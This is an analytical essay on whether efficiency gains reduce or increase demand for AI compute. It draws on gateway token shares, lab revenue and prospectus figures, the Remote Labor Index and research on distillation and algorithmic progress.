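Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway that passes requests from its customers' software to the AI models they choose. Open-weight models handled 11% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026 and 36% in July (Vercel, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*, 2026), 56% in August (Kitson, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, 2026), and above 70% in October (heise online, *Vercel-Index*, 2026). Large companies started later, and in June only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran any open-weight model (Constellation Research, *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, 2026). But on the gateway run by Databricks, which serves thousands of enterprises, the open-weight share rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November (Blake, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled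 in Enterprises*, 2026).

Vercel's data is the best evidence that current models already exceed what much paid work requires. Its customers can change models by editing one line of code, so they have little reason to stay with one that does the job badly. The average price they paid per token fell 13.6% in July, and Vercel found that it would have stayed about the same if they had used the same mix of models as in June.

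Token shares exaggerate the change in compute, however, because cheaper tokens usually take less computing to produce. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in August but accounted for only 14% of estimated spending. Proprietary prices include larger profit margins, so the open models' share of compute was probably between those two figures.

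Customers can also send easy work to cheap models while buying more of the best ones. In July, Anthropic's share of Vercel's tokens fell two points to 29.8%, but total volume grew 59%, so Anthropic's volume rose by about half. It took 65% of all spending, although it sells none of the cheapest models. A quarter of teams cut their cost per token by more than 30%, while another quarter paid at least 20% more than the month before. YipitData saw a similar split earlier in the year, when developers were turning to cheaper models and enterprises were using high-end models for a larger share of their tokens.

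The proprietary labs did less well in August. Their share of Vercel's spending fell from about 91% in July to 86%, and the average price per token dropped by 23.2%. For spending on their models to have grown that month, total volume must have risen by at least 38%. That is possible, since volume rose 59% in July. But *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that later in the autumn, token use on OpenRouter, another service that routes requests to models, rose 39% in four weeks while spending stayed flat.

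Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that the option of switching to a cheap open-weight model limits what a lab can charge, even if few buyers switch. Lower prices leave the lab with less money for its next model. A fixed need for capability in routine work could therefore slow spending on frontier models, even if better ones would have found buyers. The same competition can also push a lab to spend more, since it can't keep its prices up for long without improving its models.

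### Whether current demand is mostly waste

In *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*, Andrew Trask argues that most present demand for AI chips comes from inefficient software. He reasons that if a new version of an algorithm gets the same result with a tenth of the compute, the old version wasted 90% of the compute it used. Labs tolerated the waste because they were racing. A lab that could train a model in three months for $100 million, or in eight months for $10 million, might sensibly pay the extra $90 million to be first.

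Trask looks for remaining waste in three places. A model uses far more of its parameters for each token than the question requires, and he thinks fixing this could cut compute by a factor of 4,000 to 39 million. Models are also 10 to 40 times larger than they need to be, because they have to work out how to organise information while they learn it. Finally, labs retrain models from scratch instead of extending them, and he assumes training uses five-sevenths of a leading lab's compute. Multiplying the three savings together gives a possible reduction in compute by a factor of 140,000 to 5.5 billion.

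Trask admits that these estimates are crude and intuitive. He bases the largest factor on how many books a library section holds and how many pages a book has, but the number of pages in a book is no evidence that a model could skip the same proportion of its calculations and still answer as well. He argues more convincingly that a large gain could reach the market much faster than data-centre plans can change, because a lab can adopt a published software improvement within days, while a new chip takes months to buy and install.

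Even if Trask is right about the waste, it doesn't follow that demand will fall. Under the elasticities in the earlier table, a millionfold efficiency gain would leave buyers wanting a thousandth as many chips at an elasticity of 0.5, a little under 30% as many at 0.91, and the same number at 1. Trask also points out that a tenfold gain makes every chip ten times as productive, which he calls a boon for capability. The race he uses to explain the waste would also give labs a reason to use the savings to build better models.

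### Work above the current level

The claim that few valuable tasks remain for more capable models has the least evidence behind it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is a useful case because Moonshot designed it for long jobs by agents. On Vercel's gateway, it used about twelve times as many tokens per request as K2.5, and its daily volume tripled between its first week and the end of the month. Use of the older Kimi models fell only slightly, so Vercel concluded that the demand was new.

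That comparison doesn't rule out that customers moved to K3 from other companies' models. Vercel writes that K3 and one other open-weight model were taking on work that closed labs' models had been doing, which sounds more like customers running old tasks at a lower price. Customers probably did both, moving old tasks and adding new ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will keep gaining in repetitive automation, where the task stays the same and a cheaper model just saves money.

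New uses for ordinary computing kept appearing after 2000, from smartphones to streaming, but not fast enough to stop hardware's share of the economy from shrinking. For AI, the new use most likely to prevent a similar decline is the work that employers now pay people to do. The need for capability would be fixed only if better models remained unable to do most of that work, or if the work became worth very little once they could do it.

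## Why better models might keep repaying more compute

Amodei made the best-known case for growing returns in January 2025, days after Nvidia's shares fell. He observes that models improve smoothly as developers spend more on training them. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. A 2x efficiency gain shifts the whole curve, so the 40% model costs $5 million and the 60% model costs $50 million. A lab that had planned to spend $100 million could then save half of it. Amodei argues that the lab will instead spend at least the full amount on a better model, because more capable models are worth so much. He thinks people who expect chip orders to fall imagine AI as one product of constant quality that keeps getting cheaper.

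New training methods also give labs more ways to spend money on improving models. When Amodei wrote, labs had just begun teaching models to reason step by step with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers to practice problems. They were spending so little on it that raising the amount from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and they were working to increase it to hundreds of millions and then billions.

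The argument's weak point is its claim about value, which Amodei's numbers don't establish. In his illustration, each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points to the share of tasks solved. If every point is worth the same, this is the constant-amount row of the earlier table, and a lab's best budget doesn't change. A 2x efficiency gain would take the $100 million model from 60% to 66%, and the lab would keep spending $100 million. For the budget to rise, the tasks between 60% and 80% must be worth more than those between 40% and 60%. That is plausible, since companies pay specialists most for the hardest work, and Amodei suggests that another factor of ten may separate an undergraduate from someone with a PhD. But it depends on what customers will pay, which a scaling curve doesn't measure.

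Amodei also had reasons to want people to accept his argument. His lab needs investors to fund ever larger budgets, and his stated purpose in the essay was to defend US export controls on chips to China, which would matter much less if good AI soon needed few chips. These interests don't make him wrong, but the best test of his view is how AI buyers spend their money.

### The wage bill as the prize

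In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much full automation might be worth. Spending on computing hardware was about 0.6% of US GDP, while workers' pay was about 60%. If AI could do every job, employers would have reason to spend at least as much on compute as they now spend on wages, a hundredfold increase. Epoch AI also argues that AI able to do all remote work would more than double GDP, and cites analyses in which full automation pushes growth above 30% a year.

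The growing-returns view can rest on a less extreme assumption. If employers moved 1% of the wage bill to compute, spending on computing hardware would double.

However, employers would pay at most today's wages for AI to do the same work, and they may pay much less. Suppose a job costs an employer $60,000 a year and an AI system can do it with $600 of compute. If several companies offer such systems, competition will push the price down towards $600. Employers would then have to buy a hundred times as much of that work for total spending to reach the old wage bill, and every further efficiency gain would raise that multiple. A chip shortage would keep prices higher for a while, because employers would bid up chip rents towards the value of the work. Some of what employers spend on AI would also go to the labs' staff and shareholders instead of to chips.

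Epoch AI's argument also depends on labs scaling up for years before AI can do most jobs, and investors will fund that only if the models released along the way sell well.

### Revenue up to August 2026

Better models have sold very well so far. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the revenue run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. The total was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. At annual rates, it grew 3.1x, then 4.7x, then 7.5x. Very few technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue double it in a year.

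Adding the two labs' sales together removes the effect of Anthropic overtaking OpenAI. The total is still imprecise, because the labs count sales through cloud platforms differently. Anthropic records everything the customer pays, while OpenAI records only its own share.

Revenue growth shows that people want AI, but they may not be paying for *improvement*. Much of the growth could come from companies that are only now starting to use abilities that models have had for a year. You and Bye expect revenue would keep rising for some time even if models stopped getting better. Amodei's argument would be supported if sales sped up when models reached a new level of ability, which appears to have happened twice.

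OpenAI earned only $28 million in 2022, when its main product was GPT-3, a model that few people outside the software industry used. After it launched ChatGPT and then GPT-4, its annualized revenue reached $1 billion in 2023. Growth slowed to about 3x in 2024. You and Bye link the second acceleration to coding agents, which became reliable enough for much wider use around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* also attributes most of Anthropic's growth in 2026 to its coding agent, Claude Code.

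Anthropic's quarterly revenue shows the change clearly. The figures for 2026 come from the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), known as an S-1, and from the amendment that Rijo (2026) describes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The figure for late 2025 follows from growth rates that the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026) gives in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*

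| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | |
| October–December 2025 | about $2.0 billion | 48% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Tunguz points out that Opus 4.5 also cut the cost of completing a task, and infers that demand is highly elastic. That inference is shaky because the product got cheaper and better at the same time, so we can't tell from the jump in sales how customers would have responded to the lower price alone.

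### One adoption curve or many

By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's growth had returned to its rate before the jump, a possibility You and Bye had raised in August. New products usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the market fills up. If each new level of capability starts its own curve, labs can keep growing by reaching the next level. But if all models share one curve, a better model only speeds up adoption, and revenue will flatten once everyone who wants AI has it.

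The table fits a growth curve specific to coding agents, with a burst that lasted about two quarters. It doesn't show whether another burst will follow. By the summer, Anthropic was selling a stronger and more expensive model, Claude Fable 5, but no comparable burst came with it. You and Bye suggest that the next thresholds might be agents that can carry out large projects or do office work far beyond programming. Anthropic is aiming at both. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that the company wants millions of autonomous agents working on weeks-long assignments.

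A shortage of chips may also explain part of the slowdown. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it paid for similar compute under multi-year contracts. It wouldn't have paid those prices if it had idle chips.

The prospectus puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that the same customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Total quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold over the year, so most of the growth seems to have come from existing customers. About 250 of them each brought in more than $10 million over twelve months. These figures count against the idea that sales rose mainly because new companies were trying AI for the first time. They are still compatible with a single adoption curve, since a company that bought Claude for one team in 2025 may have later given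 it to the rest of its staff.

### The autumn of 2026

Anthropic's run rate rose from about $71 billion in late September to about $81 billion at the end of October, according to *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026). Three months at that pace would mean growth of 40% to 50%, about the same as in the third quarter. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company warned revenue growth would slow from its historical pace, but companies routinely put such warnings in a prospectus.

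OpenAI's sales were less steady. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that third-quarter revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion, almost three times the figure a year earlier. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the growth to demand for OpenAI's newer models and business products. But in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, Landymore (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company's run rate was $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before and 20% below what it had hoped for.

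Insiders blamed OpenAI's flat sales on the weak reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2, and Forlini (2026) also links the two in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. The reception can only partly explain the flat sales, because they began six weeks before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in mid-November.

Together, the two labs had a revenue run rate of roughly $131 billion at the end of October, 25% more than about three months earlier. That pace equals 2.4x a year, down from 7.5x in the first part of 2026. The estimate is rough because it combines figures from several sources and OpenAI's run rate includes a forecast of customer usage, but the slowdown is too large to be measurement error. Revenue was still growing extremely fast by normal standards. You and Bye's account of thresholds predicts a slowdown after a burst, but growth would also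 slow like this at first if revenue were approaching a ceiling.

### How much paid work is left

If AI had already taken over most of the work it could ever do, better models would bring in little extra revenue. One way to check is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

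The best model still fails on nearly three projects in five. Most paid work is probably harder for AI than these freelance projects, which come with a written brief and require no physical presence and little knowledge of the client's organisation. The labs' combined run rate had reached $30 billion by the start of 2026, soon after the best agent failed on almost every project in the index. Customers were therefore mostly paying for help with parts of a job, and the market for whole jobs had barely begun.

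The index also helps explain how smooth progress can produce a sudden jump in sales. Suppose a company pays freelancers $500 per project. It can let an AI agent try first, which costs $50, mostly for an employee's time to check the result. If the agent fails, the company hires the freelancer anyway. At a success rate of 2.5%, the agent saves an average of $12.50 in freelancer fees per project, which is less than the $50 it costs to try. Demand therefore stays at zero until the success rate passes 10%. At 21%, the company comes out $55 ahead per project. At 41.3%, it comes out about $157 ahead, so nearly doubling the success rate almost triples the net savings.

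Amodei's argument depends on this kind of increasing return, but the effect weakens as models improve. Another doubling, to 82.6%, would multiply the agent's value by only 2.3. At 100%, further improvement would add no value on these projects, and a lab would have to find harder ones. The index rose by almost 39 points in thirteen months. At that pace, which is unlikely to hold near the top, agents would complete every project by the middle of 2028.

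### What buyers pay for the best model

Prices suggest that a small lead in capability can be worth a lot. In the summer of 2026, Tunguz grouped models by price and by their scores on an intelligence index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The two most expensive, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, averaged 60.5. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 averaged 58 at 38% of the cost, so buyers of the top models paid about 2.6 times as much for a score about 4% higher. The cheapest group scored 84% as high as the top models. Tunguz puts the price gap between those two groups at 13x in one place and 20x to 100x in another.

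A 4% higher score can bring much more or much less than 4% more useful work, depending on the task. Fable 5.2's success rate on freelance projects is double that of Opus 5.5, and the company in the example above would pay about $100 more per project for it. A buyer with easier work, such as sorting invoices, would pay nothing extra. This is why cheap models can process most of the tokens on a service like Vercel's while Anthropic receives most of the money.

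These are asking prices, and they partly reflect cost, since a larger model usually needs more compute for each token. The premium is also temporary. Open-weight models catch up within months, so a lab has to earn back most of a model's cost before they do.

### Returns to being ahead

A lab might therefore use every efficiency gain to build better models even if customers as a group gain little from them. Suppose two labs split a $100 billion market equally, and each could spend $10 billion on improving its model. If only one does, it takes $20 billion of sales from the other. If both do, each still has half the market and is $10 billion worse off than if neither had spent. Yet neither can safely stop on its own, because it would save $10 billion but lose $20 billion of sales. Chip makers and data-centre owners receive the $20 billion that the labs spend, although customers pay no more for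 AI than before.

Now suppose the improvements also let the models do new work, and the market grows to $140 billion. Each lab gains $20 billion in sales from its $10 billion of spending, which pays for itself if serving the new customers costs less than $10 billion. The labs buy the same number of chips and describe their plans the same way in both cases, but only in the second does new customer demand support the spending.

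In his essay, Amodei attributes the labs' spending to the value of more capable models, but he defends export controls by the value of a lead. He argues that because AI can help build better AI, even a temporary lead could become a lasting one. In a November 2026 amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, which Nolan describes as roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress, driven largely by AI doing the research. A lab in that position might value its best model most for its own research. It would then have reason to buy compute for models it never sells, and its revenue would understate what capability is worth to it.

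The revenue figures are some evidence against a pure race. The labs' combined run rate rose 3.5-fold in about seven months, which competition for a fixed market could not have caused. In the third quarter both labs grew by about half, so neither was growing mainly at the other's expense. October and November look more like a race, because Anthropic added $10 billion to its run rate in about a month while OpenAI added nothing. Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 second, just behind Claude Fable 5.2. If the second-best model brings in no new revenue, much of the return comes from being first. But two weeks of sales are too few to show that, and OpenAI's revenue did not fall.

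Profits give more support to the racing explanation. Landymore reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that it remained far from profitable. Anthropic came much closer to covering its costs, with an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Without stock-based pay and charitable charges, Anthropic had a margin of 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter, largely because of the expensive short-term compute. So far, most of the gains from better models have gone to customers and suppliers of compute. That is typical of a race, but also of a young industry investing ahead of its sales.

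### If competition eases or capital tightens

The two motives would lead to different behaviour if one lab fell so far behind that it stopped training frontier models. A remaining lab that earns its money from new capabilities would have the same reason to spend as before, since each better model would still win it new work. A lab that spends mainly to stay ahead could cut its development compute by up to three-quarters after a 4x efficiency gain and still build the model it had planned. Either lab would probably slow down somewhat, because a lab without rivals loses sales of its own older model whenever it releases a better one.

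A shortage of capital would reduce spending whatever the labs' motive, so how hard they resist the cuts would be more useful evidence. If better models bring in new revenue, a lab that can't afford the next one gives up income. It would therefore take expensive loans or sell shares cheaply to protect its compute budget, and return to its old plans as soon as it had the money. If the labs are mainly racing each other, a shortage that hits all of them equally does them little harm, because none falls behind. They might even welcome it, and spending might not recover when funding does.

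In late 2026, OpenAI was struggling to close a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target, while Anthropic raised $81 billion by going public in November, according to Landymore. If OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, has to cut back in 2027, whether Anthropic keeps signing new contracts will be a test of its motives. Its current spending is weak evidence, because it has already committed about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure.

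## Whether efficiency gains improve the largest models or only cheapen existing ones

Amodei assumes that an efficiency gain helps training runs of every size, so that a $100 million run benefits as much as a $1 million one. Some gains do this, but others only make existing models cheaper to copy.

### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling training costs. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more organisations can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys a higher level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, when almost anyone could afford it. A researcher with $1,000 in 2021 could use about 200 times as much effective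 compute as in 2017.

Pilz and colleagues follow a single new capability as it spreads from a large investor to a mid-sized company and then to a small group. They assume that budgets stay fixed, that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and that nobody can use a model that someone else trained. The table illustrates their sequence with example training budgets of $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million.

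| | Cost of training the capability | Who can afford it | Value of the largest budget at the original efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $5 billion | Nobody | $1 billion |
| After one 10x gain | $500 million | Large investor | $10 billion |
| After two | $50 million | Mid-sized company too | $100 billion |
| After three | $5 million | Small group too | $1 trillion |

By the time the small group trains its model, the large investor can use 200 times as much effective compute as that model needs. The large investor had the capability first and has since moved on to other capabilities.

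In this model, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget trails by the time it takes efficiency to rise tenfold. That is about two years if efficiency triples each year, and one year if it rises tenfold each year. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* (Heim and Pilz) calls this gap the "critical period", because governments can use it to prepare for the spread of a dangerous capability. It is also the time a lab has to earn back the cost of its model.

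Real followers catch up faster than the model predicts. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many Chinese and open-weight developers as having about a tenth of the frontier labs' compute, yet the best open models trail by only four to ten months. Efficiency would have to rise 100x a year to close a tenfold gap in six months. Followers keep up partly because the gap in training compute is smaller than the gap in total compute, and because they have shortcuts that the leader lacks.

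In the model, the fixed-need view corresponds to a performance ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further efficiency gains barely improve the leading developer's performance. The access effect continues, and smaller developers catch up.

### Gains that work at any size

DeepSeek's V3 combined two design changes that should help both large and small models. With mixture-of-experts routing, V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. It also compresses the record of earlier text that a model keeps in memory while generating more, so each chip can handle longer texts or more users. Neither technique requires a stronger model to learn from, so the lab with the biggest budget can adopt both and put the savings into a larger model or more training.

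It is uncertain how much compute such changes save at the frontier. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, credit expert routing with a constant 2x compute saving, but they took that figure from earlier research and did not test it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, think the main benefit is being able to use more compute rather than saving it. Larger training runs tend to become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and in their view many of the most important design changes, including expert routing, let labs train at larger scales before these problems occur. A change of this kind can increase demand for chips without making any existing model cheaper.

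Patel and Han also tried to separate progress in model design from progress in data. They chose a published design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models using combinations of the two, and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Most of the data improvement came from filtering out poor text, which they suspect matters less for large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, but a large one has room for nearly everything, and overly strict filtering means training it on the same pages many times.

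If that is right, much of the progress researchers measure on small models is of limited use to the leading labs. But Patel and Han's largest runs used about 400,000 times less compute than Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1, so their view of large models is an informed guess.

### Gains that grow with scale

Some techniques save a larger share of compute in bigger runs. Gundlach and colleagues describe this by treating the efficiency gain as a function of compute. If an old method needs compute C and a new one gets the same result with C/f(C), the gain is f(C). Developers using the most compute benefit most if f rises with C, and all developers benefit equally if f is constant.

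In one comparison, the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017, to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending the trend gives a gain of about 77x at 2017 compute levels and, even for an early version of the Transformer, 352x at 2023 levels. A second gain, from dividing compute better between larger models and more training text, also grew with scale and had reached 3.7x by 2023.

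In their reconstruction, efficiency rose 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, and these two changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Everything else they counted contributed about 2.6x, or 9% a year.

The large numbers are extrapolated from much smaller experiments. The biggest models tested had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used roughly 100,000 times less compute than the 2023 runs that the trend is meant to describe. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites a total of 6,930x from another version of the paper, about twice as high. There is better evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale than there is for how much it grows.

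Efficiency gains that grow with scale give buyers a reason to spend more on training. Suppose a method's efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, so that ten times the compute provides 20 times the effective compute. The buyer from the earlier model gains $100 million from each tenfold increase in effective compute and spends $43 million. With this method, ten times the compute is worth $130 million to the buyer, and its best budget rises to about $57 million. If value instead doubles with each tenfold increase in effective compute, the buyer spends 39% of that value on compute, compared with 30% if efficiency did not depend on scale.

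These gains also mean that some of what researchers record as algorithmic progress results from higher spending. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers with expert routing. The series becomes 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. A lab that stopped enlarging its training runs would forgo further gains of this kind, and small developers never had most of them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in about a decade for tiny runs of 10^16 FLOP, less than chips did.

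### Distillation

Distillation works only if there is already a stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek used R1 as the teacher and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models as the students. Epoch AI lists their scores on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
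| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Computing per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used, so the 32B student needs only about 14% less than R1, although it takes up far less memory. The 7B student needs about a fifth of R1's computing per token. It does almost as well as R1 on MATH but scores more than 20 points lower on each of the harder tests. The smallest student scores 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing among the four answers would get 25%.

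Distillation therefore preserves the easier abilities and fails first on the hard problems, the ones that justify paying for a frontier model. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep them all.

Distillation lets a follower reach existing capabilities with less compute, but doesn't help it surpass them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that a lab whose largest training run used 10^25 FLOP can distil the result into a cheaper model, but can't use distillation to get beyond it with the same compute. Reported savings can also mislead, because they usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute,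 but that 3% was in addition to the compute already used to train the teacher.

A frontier lab can also distill its own models. It might train a model that is too expensive to sell widely, then sell a smaller student model. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Distillation makes a large training run more attractive when the lab can recover the large model's cost by selling its cheap students.

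### Compute at the frontier, technique below it

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much of the improvement in models came from compute and how much from technique. They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then used a regression to attribute differences in score to training compute, progress across the field, each developer's own methods (the "secret sauce") and factors specific to each model.

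Compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The top score rose from 30% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while training compute rose about 5,000-fold. The improvement was 2.5 in log-odds, the scale the regression uses. Compute contributed 2.9, progress across the field 0.7 and the developer's methods 0.3. These add up to more than 2.5 because GPT-4.5 scored lower than the regression predicts from its compute and developer.

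Technique matters much more below the frontier. The smallest amount of compute any major developer used to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, or about 8,000-fold if small developers are included. Among the major developers, progress across the field and firms' own methods contributed about equally to the fall. A model for a customer who needed only that level of capability could therefore be trained with a small fraction of the original compute.

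GPT-4.5's compute is an outside estimate, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If the true figure were a tenth as large, the regression's coefficient implies that compute would still have contributed about 2.1. Mertens and colleagues also reran the analysis without the estimates for closed models, and compute remained the main driver. They left out reasoning models, which is a bigger limitation. Adding ten of them made frontier progress less dependent on scale, and the leading models are now reasoning models.

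The paper also doesn't show that better techniques fail in large models. The authors ran separate regressions for the larger and smaller models of major developers, and by their formula the field's progress was worth about 50x for the larger half and less than 2x for the smaller. Each regression covers only 61 models, and the result for the smaller half is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. Still, gains that increase with scale would produce this pattern. Better techniques look minor at the frontier partly because compute grew so much there.

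### Why estimates of yearly progress disagree

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used results from many tests to place models on a single scale of capability. With their main method, they estimated that the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6x a year. When they instead tracked the least compute that reached each level, their estimates ranged from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2x to 6x a year, based on a 2024 study.

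| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.6x | Small models with public designs and data |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | Pre-training, extrapolated to large runs |
| Tadepalli | 2.5x | Four estimates pooled, mainly for running models |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5x | Progress across the field, without reasoning models |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | Many benchmarks combined |
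| Epoch AI | 10x | Best guess for all training, with a range of 2x to 50x |

Part of the disagreement comes from what the estimates include. Epoch AI's older figure of 3x covers only pre-training, but later training gave early reasoning models a further gain of roughly 10x on some tests. Including distilled models, or models tuned to do well on the tests, also raises an estimate.

The highest estimates of efficiency gains mostly measure how fast other labs catch up with a leading model that was trained inefficiently. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and it performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Algorithms obviously didn't improve that fast. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so a better-run lab could match it with less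 compute, using methods it may already have had.

The speed of catching up matters to a customer waiting for a cheap version of an existing model, while a lab planning its next model needs to know how fast the most efficient methods are improving. Estimates near 3x for the best methods and 10x or more for catching up can both be right. Using the higher figure for both would exaggerate how much better a frontier lab's next model can be on the same budget.

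### How each kind of gain affects a frontier lab

Suppose a frontier model costs $2 billion to develop and earns $400 million a month after running costs, until cheap copies appear eight months later. It earns $3.2 billion in total. If better distillation lets rivals copy it in four months, it earns only $1.6 billion, and the lab would have been better off not training it. The growing-returns view can therefore be wrong even if customers would pay for better models.

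If the gain also halves the cost of the lab's next model, though, the lab spends $1 billion to earn $1.6 billion in four months, the same return per dollar as before. If it releases a new model each time the copies catch up, it spends $3 billion a year on development both before and after the gain. With scale-dependent methods, it could do better by training larger models, because rivals with less compute save less.

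Labs can also use cheaper copies of existing models as AI researchers. Tadepalli models research as a mix of tasks that AI can do and tasks that still need people. If AI could do half the tasks, his preferred assumptions imply that even an unlimited supply of it would raise research output only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the rest. A more capable model raises that limit by doing more of the tasks. Efficiency gains that only make today's models cheaper can therefore speed up research on better ones, but each further gain helps less.

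A lab can also slow its imitators by keeping its strongest models to itself or selling them only to selected customers. Rivals then have less to distill, and they already have to do much of the reinforcement learning for long, varied tasks themselves. But the lab has to recover the cost of a model it doesn't sell by using it for research or to train models it does sell.

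## What happened to training runs as efficiency improved

The largest training runs have grown for more than a decade, even as training methods became more efficient. A lab that wanted only a fixed level of capability would have made its runs smaller. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, OpenAI, 2020) measured the efficiency gains in the early part of that period. Hernandez and Brown trained published image-recognition designs and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 model that set off the current interest in neural networks. By 2019, the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet.

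Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective training compute, which also accounts for efficiency gains, rose 7.5 million-fold over the same period, which implies a 25-fold gain in efficiency. By 2018, a lab that needed only AlexNet's accuracy could have reached it with 4% of the original compute.

The 7.5 million figure is rough because it multiplies the growth of the largest training runs of any kind by an efficiency gain measured on one image test. Hernandez and Brown were unsure how far that gain applied to other tasks, although they found faster gains in translation and game playing. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through its data but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62, and counting only those 62 would reduce the 44x gain to 30x. Corrections of that size are small compared with a 300,000-fold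 increase in compute.

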